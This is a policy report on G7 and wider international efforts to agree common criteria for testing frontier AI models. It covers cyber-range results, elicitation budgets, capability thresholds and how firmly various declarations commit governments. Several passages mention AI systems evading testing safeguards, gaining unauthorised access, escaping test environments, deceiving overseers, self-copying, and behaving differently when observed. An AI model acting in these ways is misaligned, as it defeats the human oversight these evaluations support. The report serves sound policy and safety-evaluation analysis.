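# International agreement on common evaluation criteria for advanced AI models: the G7 and similar statements

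## What are common evaluation criteria, and who would have to agree on them?

Common evaluation criteria for advanced AI would be an agreement among governments on which of the most capable AI models to test, for which risks, by which methods, and against which thresholds, and on how to report the results. Governments have pursued such an agreement since 2023, mostly through the G7 (an informal group of seven rich democracies plus the European Union) and partly through wider or looser groups of states. Nearly everything they have issued is non-binding, and by early December 2026 they had no full set of common criteria. But some governments test models, and their technical institutes have started writing down shared good practice.

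The models in question are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers call them frontier models, and diplomats often write "advanced AI systems" for roughly the same thing.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Hacking is probably the easiest risk to illustrate, because a tester can see fairly clearly whether the model broke into a system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tests hacking with cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks that experts build from hosts, services and vulnerabilities. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the rest of the attack itself.

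On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its toughest cyber range without human help. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges, and its designers did not plant a vulnerable path for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage; the median was 15.4 hours and $168.

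Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the result reflects the model's underlying ability. Members of the public might be able to do much less with the released product.

The result also depends on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's model on an easier range, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI gave the model ten attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). The model finished three times and completed 22 steps on average. A tester with a tenth of the token budget would probably have reported a weaker model, because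 performance was still improving when the budget ran out. AISI expected a larger budget to produce better results.

Then someone has to decide what counts as too dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions should apply. Companies often set the thresholds in use. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" cyber level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. The results seem to show that the models meet the second condition, but a simulated company network is weaker evidence for the first, which concerns many real systems.

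### The six parts of common criteria

Two governments may both "evaluate frontier models" but do it in quite different ways. They would have to agree on six things for their results to be comparable.

1. Which models the criteria cover. Governments could draw the line by the computing power used in training, by measured ability, or by a list of developers. They would also need a rule for updates. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview on the same 32-step range, The Decoder reported, the model finished in six attempts out of ten instead of three.

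2. Which risks to test for. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. Agreeing on a heading is the easy part. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry body's survey of company safety policies, found that only some of them separate deliberate misuse from hazards that nobody intended.

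3. Which methods to use, and how much elicitation. This covers the tasks themselves, the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools and the scoring.

4. Which thresholds to apply, and what should happen when a model crosses one.

5. What to report, and to whom. Canada's AI Safety Institute has argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method. It would still hold back details such as biological-weapons or cyber datasets, which could help an attacker, or could end up in training data and spoil the test.

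6. Who tests, and with what access. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without safeguards only because OpenAI let it. An institute that buys access like any other customer gets the finished product with the safeguards on.

The difficulty is clearest in testing methods. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular reported that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in one of its test suites, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The same model beat AISI's hardest range in every completed run. These results can both be true, since Irregular's suite used real software and hardware and AISI's range is a simulated network. But a minister who read only one of them would get a very different idea of the model from a minister who read only the other. Test conditions also differ. OpenAI has disclosed that in other tests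 of its models AISI deliberately left internet access on so that the models could fetch tools as a real attacker would, while Irregular had meant to keep its tests cut off from the internet.

### Who would have to agree

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the EU at G7 meetings. The presidency rotates each year. Canada held it in 2025, France holds it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. The presiding country hosts the summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings, and pays for the work. The EU never holds the presidency because it is a bloc of 27 countries, not a single nation (Malay Mail, 2026).

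The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) describes the group as having "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". It has no treaty or constitution either, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)*. So the G7 cannot oblige a member, let alone a company, to do anything. Its leaders sign soft law, meaning written commitments that carry political weight but that no court will enforce. An old EUbusiness guide, from when Russia belonged and the group was the G8, calls the leaders' decisions "'politically' very binding" because leaders make them personally and very publicly.

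Other bodies would do much of the technical work. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent staff, supplies the G7 with research and hosts a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") brings together government testing institutes, which compare methods and publish guidance. International standards bodies such as ISO publish voluntary technical standards, which regulators and buyers can later require.

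The G7's membership differs from the Network's. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy, both in the G7, are not members in their own right. China is in neither group, although Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, described it as challenging, and by some accounts overtaking, the early American and G7 lead in AI. Developers, who control access to the models before release, also belong to neither. Criteria that the G7 agreed on would therefore still need a good deal of cooperation from non-members.

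### How firm a commitment is

No G7 text is legally binding, so its force depends on the wording. University of Toronto researchers, who have tracked G7 promises since 1996, set out their rules in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They count a sentence as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future, and collectively agreed. The verbs "commit", "pledge" and "promise" qualify. "Encourage", "promote" and "support" may qualify, depending on context, and "welcome" and "urge" do not.

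The manual also accepts "agree", which American negotiators try to keep out of such texts. The United States has told the UN's International Law Commission that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for instruments that create legal obligations. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a document counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding. The usual substitute for "shall" is "will", which is about the strongest wording used in G7 statements.

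An invented clause on hacking risk shows the range. Each version below is firmer than the one above it.

| Wording | Which of the six parts it fixes |
|---|---|
| "We recognise the importance of evaluating advanced AI models." | None |
| "We encourage developers to evaluate advanced AI models for cyber risks." | The risk, in broad terms |
| "We will work towards common methods for evaluating advanced AI models for cyber risks." | The risk; methods are a goal with no content yet |
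| "Our institutes will test advanced AI models for cyber risks on a shared set of ranges, with the same tools, token budget and number of attempts." | The risk, the methods and elicitation, and who tests |
| "By 1 July 2027 our institutes will test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the shared ranges, under the conditions above, before release and with safeguards off. They will send each other the results, and will ask for extra safeguards on any model that completes the hardest range in five of ten attempts." | All six |

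The third version is the easiest to misread. A government could honour it by holding one workshop a year, but the firm verb "will" and the mention of methods make it look like progress on testing. The fourth version obliges institutes to run particular tests, but each government still decides which models count as advanced and what to do about a bad result. Only the last version would let an outsider check, on a given date and for a given model, whether the governments had done what they promised. Even then, the governments would only be asking the developer for safeguards, and compelling the developer would take domestic law.

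How firmly ministers commit to something is also separate from how precisely they define it. Kirton's list of 24 AI commitments from the G7's 2018 summit at Charlevoix includes "Foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency", which specifies none of the six parts. A count of commitments is therefore a poor guide to agreement on testing. A tester might well find a fully specified method that ministers merely encourage more useful than a firm pledge that specifies nothing.

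Governments argue over single verbs. In its comments on *Elements of a political declaration*, a draft about protecting civilians in urban warfare, the United States recommended replacing "ensure" with "strengthen" or "promote". American officials said that "ensure" suggested a legal requirement that did not exist and set an unrealistic goal. Both objections would apply to an AI text in which governments promised to ensure that frontier models are safe.

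### Why governments want common criteria, and why some doubt the need

The usual argument for common criteria is that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", in the words of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, and that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A government may have to decide how to treat a model built by a company in another country and tested by an institute in a third. It can rely on the institute's result only if it knows what the result means.

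Another reason is to avoid duplicating work. If a good cyber range takes a well-funded institute five months to build, it makes little sense for ten institutes each to build one, or for a developer to go through ten overlapping tests before each release. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, has published advice through the Network on what testers should prioritise when they are short of time, computing power, access and expertise.

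Comparability seems to be the best argument for common criteria, given how far apart the AISI and Irregular results for GPT-6 Astra appear. AISI expects evaluations to be easier to compare if leading institutes agree on practices.

The doubts are partly about how quickly models outgrow tests. In April no model had beaten anything harder than the 32-step range, but by December two had solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI tried them on it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quoted. A test named in a summit text could be useless before the next summit. That is a good reason to leave the choice of tests to technical institutes, which can update them, but it isn't a reason to avoid agreeing on the other parts.

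If every government runs the same range, a dangerous ability that the range misses will go unnoticed everywhere, and developers will have one obvious target to train for. A reader learns more from Irregular's and AISI's suites together than from either alone. INESIA advises testers to begin by asking what decision a test will inform, and governments facing different decisions may reasonably want different tests. To allow for this, governments could standardise the conditions and the reporting while leaving institutes free to add their own tasks.

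Some governments give AI risks a lower priority. Kirton counts 47 commitments in the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI, only eight of which recognised any risks. Kirton describes the American approach as "innovation-first", with companies largely regulating themselves, and the European one as preferring heavier rules. A government that trusts companies to test their own models has less reason to want common criteria, and more reason to worry that other countries will require companies to meet them before selling there.

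## What have the G7's own statements said about evaluating advanced models?

The G7's most detailed text on testing AI models is also its oldest, a code of conduct that the leaders endorsed in October 2023. Under the code, developers should test their models before release, bring in outside testers as well, and publish what they find. The 2025 texts were mostly about getting more people to use AI. In 2026 ministers returned to dangerous capabilities, and by October they were discussing loss of control, but they offered only more talks on how to measure these risks.

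### The 2023 code of conduct

Japan began the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, during its 2023 G7 presidency. Digital ministers met online on 7 September that year to agree on what to submit to the leaders. At that meeting, the G7 (2023) planned guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The ministers focused mainly on foundation models (large models that can do many different tasks) and generative AI. The leaders issued their own statement on 30 October, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, which the digital-policy research group CAIDP maintains.

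That statement came with eleven guiding principles for developers and a longer code that spells them out. The first item in both is that developers should take "appropriate measures" to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle", both before and after they put a system on the market. The code also recommends "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model do something harmful. It recommends testing in secure environments and at several points in development, especially before release.

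The G7 says developers should check whether a model lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, has offensive hacking abilities, could interfere with critical infrastructure, or could copy itself or train other models. It also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy as risks. For each significant new release, developers should publish a report with details of their evaluations and the results of their red-teaming.

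The code touches on most of the six parts of common criteria, but it wouldn't make two companies' results comparable. It doesn't specify how many attempts, how large a token budget or which tools a model should get. A developer that tried an attack once and a developer that tried it a thousand times could both truthfully report that they had red-teamed for cyber risks. The code's closest thing to a threshold is a line that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights, and each developer has to decide for itself what counts as substantial.

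The code is weaker as a commitment than it looks. The leaders "call on" developers to commit to it but set no date. "Call on" is close to "urge", which the University of Toronto researchers do not count as a commitment. The code itself uses the firmer verb "commit", but the organisations that "commit to devote attention to" the listed risks are companies. The governments promised little more than to review the two texts and update them when necessary, though they had few testers of their own to offer at the time, as the UK launched its AI Safety Institute (now AISI) only that November.

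### Kananaskis and Montréal, 2025

Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, developed a reporting framework for the code, the voluntary questionnaire that the OECD hosts. The questionnaire formally opened in February 2025. The part of the code about testing got no similar mechanism, and the G7 focused on other subjects under Canada's presidency in 2025.

The firm commitments in "AI for Prosperity", the leaders' statement from Kananaskis on 17 June 2025, concern the use of AI. The leaders promised that they "will leverage our existing government AI expertise" to set up a G7 AI Network. This network exists to help governments adopt AI, for instance by building a catalogue of software that members can share, and is separate from the similarly named network of testing institutes. The leaders also told ministers to "explore strategic investments" that would speed up adoption in the public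 sector, including large language models. They asked for some measurement, since the network is supposed to make sure that government AI has "measurable and real benefits". On trust, they relied on the Hiroshima work, according to CAIDP.

Some observers thought this was a poor use of a summit. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* pointed to the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), attacks on data centres, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Anthropic had just placed its Claude Opus 4 model under its second-highest internal safety classification, after unexpected gains in capability during development. The commentary argued that companies were already dealing with models that had crossed dangerous thresholds, while the leaders concentrated on adoption. By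 Kirton's count, few Kananaskis commitments recognised any risk, which suggests that adoption largely crowded out testing. There is a reasonable case for making adoption a G7 priority, because governments and small firms were slow to take up AI and the leaders could do something about that directly, but this doesn't explain why it had to crowd out testing.

The ministerial declaration that followed on 9 December is the weakest on evaluation. In Montréal the G7 (2025) wrote that "we recognize the role of the Code of Conduct Reporting Framework", and noted "the interest in its continued uptake". The ministers encouraged the OECD to "explore opportunities to facilitate participation" by helping readers understand the reports that developers publish. This is the declaration's only request connected with evaluating advanced models, and it sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to test anything.

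In the Montréal text, ministers named no specific AI danger, such as hacking or weapons. They mentioned a "need to increase trust in AI systems" through approaches that vary by sector and risk. The word "evaluating" occurs once, in a passage about whether privacy-enhancing technologies work. The text is about as weak as the weakest invented clause in the previous section, and arguably a little weaker, because the ministers recognised a questionnaire rather than evaluation.

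The same declaration records a new pilot working group on quantum technologies, which was to inform joint research and consider the technology's effects on society as it moved towards commercial and military use. Ministers could have created a similar group for model testing, but they seem either not to have wanted one or to have been unable to agree on it.

### Paris and Évian, 2026

Six months later the tone had changed, and digital ministers made "Promoting Secure AI" the first priority in the declaration they issued in Paris on 29 May 2026. In it, the G7 (2026) recognised that AI can carry risks from "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities", and that malicious actors may misuse it for malicious cyber activity or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

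One sentence comes close to common criteria. The ministers wrote that they "will initiate discussions" during France's presidency, with participants including the OECD and members of the Network. The discussions would be meant to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", promote innovation and drive adoption.

The ministers used the firm verb "will" and set a deadline of sorts, the end of the presidency, but they promised little. One meeting would be enough to initiate discussions, even if nobody agreed on anything. Their wording is also a bit weaker than "We will work towards common methods", because two frameworks can be comparable without having much in common. A table comparing the two might satisfy the ministers' wording.

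The sentence is also specifically about risk assessment frameworks, the procedures by which a company or government decides which dangers to look for and how serious they are. Comparing frameworks would help with the choice of risks and thresholds, and could reveal the kind of difference that the Frontier Model Forum found among company safety policies. But comparable frameworks do not guarantee comparable test results, which also depend on methods and elicitation. The most useful part of the sentence was therefore probably the inclusion of the Network's members in the discussions, because the Network's institutes run the tests.

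The ministers agreed more easily on children's online safety. In the same declaration, they supported seven common principles for protecting minors, including age checks, safety by design and parental controls. The declaration also included France's promise to "initiate discussions" on a scientific initiative to study the digital services that minors use. By October, France had proposed an international platform for that research, and the members planned talks on launching it. So a promise to "initiate discussions" can lead to a proposal within five months when a presidency pushes for it.

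The Paris declaration uses the word "safety" only in its passages about minors. For AI, the ministers wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy". But when the UK government published the text, it put "AI safety" first in its list of G7 commitments. This could be just a label on a web page, or a sign that the government wanted to read slightly more into the text than was there.

The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June, two months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Their statement treated frontier models largely as a problem for banks. According to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026), the leaders concluded that the risks require financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate. They gave finance ministers and central bank governors the job of examining what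 AI means for the financial sector.

iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* has a slightly broader version of the task, in which finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts would assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. "Task" is stronger than "encourage", and here it has named recipients. The assessment, however, is of the economy. A central bank can estimate what would happen if somebody used a frontier model against payment systems without ever running the model, but it would do better with a tester's results in hand, and the reported tasks do not include producing any.

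The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which countries other than the United States would get access to advanced American models. The scheme might matter more for testing than anything in the statement, because an institute can only test a model it has access to. But permission to use a finished product would give an institute much less access than AISI had to GPT-6.2 Astra.

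### The chair's statement of October 2026

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken with G7 counterparts that day about establishing an international organisation to deal with AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The G7 digital ministers met online under a French chair on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on the security of frontier AI models. The presidency issues a chair's statement on its own responsibility, and the statement need not commit the other members.

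Japan's communications ministry published a provisional Japanese translation the next day. The fullest account of it is *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by the editor of a Japanese news site, 春夏冬 (2026). The English terms below are translated back from the Japanese, so individual words may differ from the original.

The statement divides the risks into two groups. The first covers cyber security problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The second is misuse by malicious actors in the same areas as the Paris declaration: cyber attacks and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The text that ministers had agreed in May did not mention loss of control. The addition is significant because a model that behaves dangerously on its own needs different tests from one that follows a dangerous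 user's instructions. Testers would have to examine what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, and whether it behaves differently when it can detect that it is being observed.

The ministers discussed what measures providers of frontier models could take at every stage of development to identify, assess and mitigate risks, including before and during release to the market. This wording follows the opening of the 2023 code almost phrase by phrase, including the part about "prior to and throughout their deployment and placement on the market", so the inclusion of the stage before release, which 春夏冬 singles out as notable, is less new than it looks. In 2023 the leaders endorsed a text that told developers they *should* take such measures, whereas in 2026 the chair reported a discussion of measures they *could* take.

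The chair reported that members' approaches were converging within their jurisdictions. That would be progress if it means that Canada, Japan and the EU now expect roughly the same tests from a developer. But the reported text doesn't identify the approaches or how they are converging, so outsiders can't check.

The statement is most direct about information sharing. It records a need for a coordinated and convergent approach among G7 members to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks and incidents connected with frontier models. Of the six parts, this covers what to report and to whom. It leaves a lot open, including what counts as an "incident", which could mean a successful attack on a hospital or a model that got out of a test environment and harmed nobody. If one government reported only attacks and another reported every escape, their reports could not be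 combined. The statement also records only that members need such an approach, and does not promise that they will build one.

For the practical work, the chair pointed to bodies that already exist. National institutions could contribute, and so could four international ones:

- the Network
- standards organisations, in particular ISO-IEC, which works worldwide, and the European bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC
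- the OECD's working party on AI governance
- the Hiroshima reporting framework, to which 31 organisations had replied in its latest round

Relying on existing bodies makes sense as a way to avoid spending two years designing a new institution. But the chair only listed useful bodies, without giving any of them a task or a deadline. None of them is responsible for deciding which test results indicate too much danger. Their work with developers and independent experts would be voluntary, so a company could still refuse to give a tester access before release.

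The OECD was the only guest at the ministers' session on AI security. Kenya and South Korea, which both belong to the Network, took part in the meeting, but France had invited them only to the session on protecting minors. If the G7 wants the Network to do the technical work, it will eventually need to involve those governments.

### The option of a high-level group

In October, the idea of a dedicated high-level group attracted the most attention. According to the chair, members considered it among several possible ways to strengthen coordination. They did not decide to create it.

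Its purpose would be to connect parts of the G7 that currently deal with AI separately. A footnote to the statement lists four existing channels:

| Channel | Who is in it, or where it sits |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | No membership given; it supports the digital ministers |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cyber security agencies and centres |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks |
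| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | The foreign ministers' track under France's presidency |

If a government institute found that an unreleased model could break into the networks of large banks, it would probably tell its digital ministry and the national cyber agency. The people responsible for the banks sit in a different G7 group, and the diplomats who might have to call another government sit in another. A high-level group could bring them together quickly, and the chair's statement says such a group could help with serious, fast-moving developments that cut across several fields.

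This would be a coordinating body, though, quite far from the organisation Solomon described in September. Nothing in the reported text would have it run tests or write criteria. It would also benefit from criteria of its own, because "serious" doesn't set a measurable threshold. One member could reasonably think AISI's Zero Energy result was serious enough for a meeting, while another discounted it because the network was simulated. The best argument for the group may be that if members agreed beforehand on which results from which tests would trigger a meeting, they would have agreed on a small piece of common evaluation criteria.

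The foreign ministers, whose track includes the Ise-Shima group, met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. The opening sections of the declaration published on 11 November cover Ukraine and Iran (G7, 2026). These sections do not mention AI testing, and the cyber item in them is support for Ukraine's civilian networks.

### Three years of texts compared

The table compares the code and the three digital ministers' texts with the six parts of common criteria. It leaves out the two leaders' statements, whose main AI tasks concerned adoption (Kananaskis) and finance (Évian). The last column is based on the published account of the Japanese translation.

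| Part | Code of conduct, October 2023 | Montréal, December 2025 | Paris, May 2026 | Chair's statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | The most advanced systems, with no dividing line | "Advanced AI systems", in passing | AI systems and models in general | Frontier models and systems, with no dividing line |
| Which risks | Weapons (including nuclear), hacking, infrastructure, self-copying, social harms | None specified | Design flaws, cyber weaknesses, misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological or radiological purposes | Cyber problems, loss of control, and the same kinds of misuse |
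| Which methods | Internal and external testing, such as red-teaming | None | Talks on comparing risk assessment frameworks | None; refers to the Network and standards bodies |
| Which thresholds | No "substantial risks", left undefined | None | None | None |
| What to report, to whom | Developers publish evaluation details and red-teaming results | Recognises the voluntary questionnaire | Praises the revised questionnaire | A need for a coordinated approach to information on risks and incidents |
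| Who tests, with what access | Developers, plus independent testers | Not covered | Not covered | National bodies and independent experts could help; developers cooperate voluntarily |

The range of risks has narrowed since 2023. Bias and other social harms no longer appear in the passages on dangerous models, which now deal mostly with security. This could make agreement on testing easier, because hacking is simpler to measure than harm to democracy and governments disagree less about whether hacking is bad. The code listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both 2026 texts list only the first three. The published texts give no reason for the omission.

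Loss of control, by contrast, has returned to the G7's list of risks. The 2023 code included a version of it, the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models. Ministers dropped the subject in Montréal and Paris, and the French chair restored it in October under a broader name. Over three years, the G7 thus removed every risk from its list and then restored some, so the October statement returns to some of the concerns of 2023 as much as it advances on them.

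The Montréal declaration is the clearest step backwards, although the ministers never withdrew or criticised the code. The wording on methods has also become less detailed. As of October 2026, the G7's description of a good test is still the one in the code, which covers checkpoints, secure environments and outside testers. None of the later ministerial texts adds a testing procedure to it.

The G7's statements now give governments more scope to see evidence for themselves. In 2023 the leaders asked companies to test their models and limited their own role to reviewing the documents. By 2026 ministers were referring to public institutes that could do some of the work and to information that governments should share with each other. But the ministers' firmest commitment on comparing risk assessments is still the one from May, that they "will initiate discussions". Those discussions should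 begin during the French presidency, which ends on 31 December.

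## What have other groups of governments agreed on testing?

In forums outside the G7, governments have also agreed that advanced AI should be tested, but at the largest summits they have said little about how. Leaders went furthest in autumn 2026, when they called for mandatory testing before release in one document and promised a common evaluation framework in another. Neither document has a deadline, and the United States had not signed either when they were published. The most precise promises about dangerous test results came from companies, at Seoul in 2024.

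### From a transatlantic roadmap to Bletchley

The earliest of these texts is a joint roadmap on evaluation and measurement tools for trustworthy AI. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum where the two sides coordinated policy, published it on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The roadmap covers AI in general and contains nothing specific to frontier models. Officials planned to agree on shared terms, build a common hub of metrics and methods, and track existing and emerging risks. By May 2023 they had published a first list of 65 terms.

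A shared glossary is useful because two testers who mean different things by "robustness" can't compare their results on it. The roadmap was more practical than most of what came later, but it was slow, and the two sides did not use it to develop a shared test for the general-purpose models that soon dominated the debate.

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders endorsed their code of conduct, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a UK-hosted summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories included all seven G7 states, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The governments set an agenda to study the risks together and build their own policies, which would include "appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing. They added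 that their approaches might differ with national circumstances, and none of these commitments required them to compare test results.

The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met several leading developers. They discussed testing models before and after release, with governments taking part in tests for national security and other serious risks. The UK published the outcome as a chair's statement, so it carried less formal weight than the declaration, but it gave governments a role in testing, which the larger group had not done.

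### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit, where sixteen developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks before and during training as well as before release, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". A company that couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France.

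The companies promised thresholds, a consequence for crossing them, and a deadline. No government text covered here combines all three. But the promises share a weakness with the G7 code, because each company decided for itself how much risk was too much. The companies also qualified their promises on outside evaluation with "as appropriate", and not all of them published a framework on time.

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier models. Their examples included a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight through deception or by copying itself. They wanted proposals in time for the French summit. All seven G7 states signed the statement. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign.

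This was only a plan to write proposals, but it is probably the closest that a large group of governments has come to agreeing on thresholds. The day before, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had issued a separate Seoul Declaration, which said less about thresholds but backed cooperation among testing institutes. The Network grew from that cooperation.

### Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

On 11 February 2025 about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, the EU and five of the G7 states, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The signatories wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but they were more interested in jobs, energy use and access to the technology. They did not adopt the shared thresholds and made no specific promise about evaluating frontier models.

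The United States and the UK declined to sign. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. It objected partly because the text was too thin, so a government that declines to sign may still be willing to commit to more. American officials objected mainly to regulation.

Both countries endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations had joined within days. They took note of a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and good practice. In a separate voluntary pledge, some frontier developers promised to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings, which would be useful because a safeguard that works in English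 can fail in another language. But the declaration does not require governments to test frontier models, or developers to let governments test them.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway opened a one-page text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), for other leaders to sign. The leaders say they have recently seen AI systems get around testing safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and gain unauthorised access to real systems. They make three requests, each to a different group.

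They want "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" from companies, and enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They say governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

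"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the text, but its meaning is unclear. The leaders apply it to the protocols that companies would develop, and they do not mention a law. A developer could make testing mandatory under its own internal rules, choose the tests itself, and arguably give the leaders what they asked for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, took the phrase to mean that no model should launch without testing, which is probably what the leaders intended. But they asked governments only for standards and transparency, and that request was the natural place to promise legislation if they had wanted to.

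The request for "sufficient access to assess risks" is useful because it states what the access is for, so somebody could judge whether the access given is enough. Access to the finished product with its safeguards on probably would not be. Under the G7 chair's statement a month later, by contrast, developers would cooperate with testers voluntarily.

The leaders assumed that someone would define thresholds, but they named none and did not say whether the new institution or its member states would set them. They did say that states would meet if a threshold was crossed.

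According to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined the call at its launch. The 22 include the president of the European Commission and both the president and prime minister of Finland. The Dutch government published the call the next day, and Stanciuc then gave the total as 21 countries plus the Commission.

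Canada and Germany were the only G7 states on the launch list. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed for Canada, Chancellor Friedrich Merz for Germany, and Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. The other countries were Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

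France, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States were not on the list, and neither were China and India. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also noted that South Korea was absent. Five of the Network's ten members were on the list (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore), but the UK and the United States, which have the best-known government testers, were not.

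A government's absence from the list is weak evidence that it disagrees. Le Monde Informatique made this point about France, whose minister for AI had not commented, and the call remained open for endorsement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, a larger group of major economies. He may have preferred not to commit himself before then.

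### What the Paris Call promises

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. This text is separate from the 2025 summit statement and from the declaration that G7 ministers issued in Paris in May.

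The main promise is in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), where governments, researchers and companies commit to "establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They say common technical standards, evaluation tools and methods would support it. The commitment is much stronger than the G7 ministers' promise in May, which was only to start discussions on making frameworks comparable. The signatories would build the common framework on existing ones, but they do not say which ones, who would write the new one, or when.

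The list of risks is also fuller than the G7's. According to the complete text on Government.nl, the framework would focus on dangerous misuse, including for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would also focus on risks from growing autonomy or from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), including loss of control. The G7 had left nuclear risks out of both its 2026 texts.

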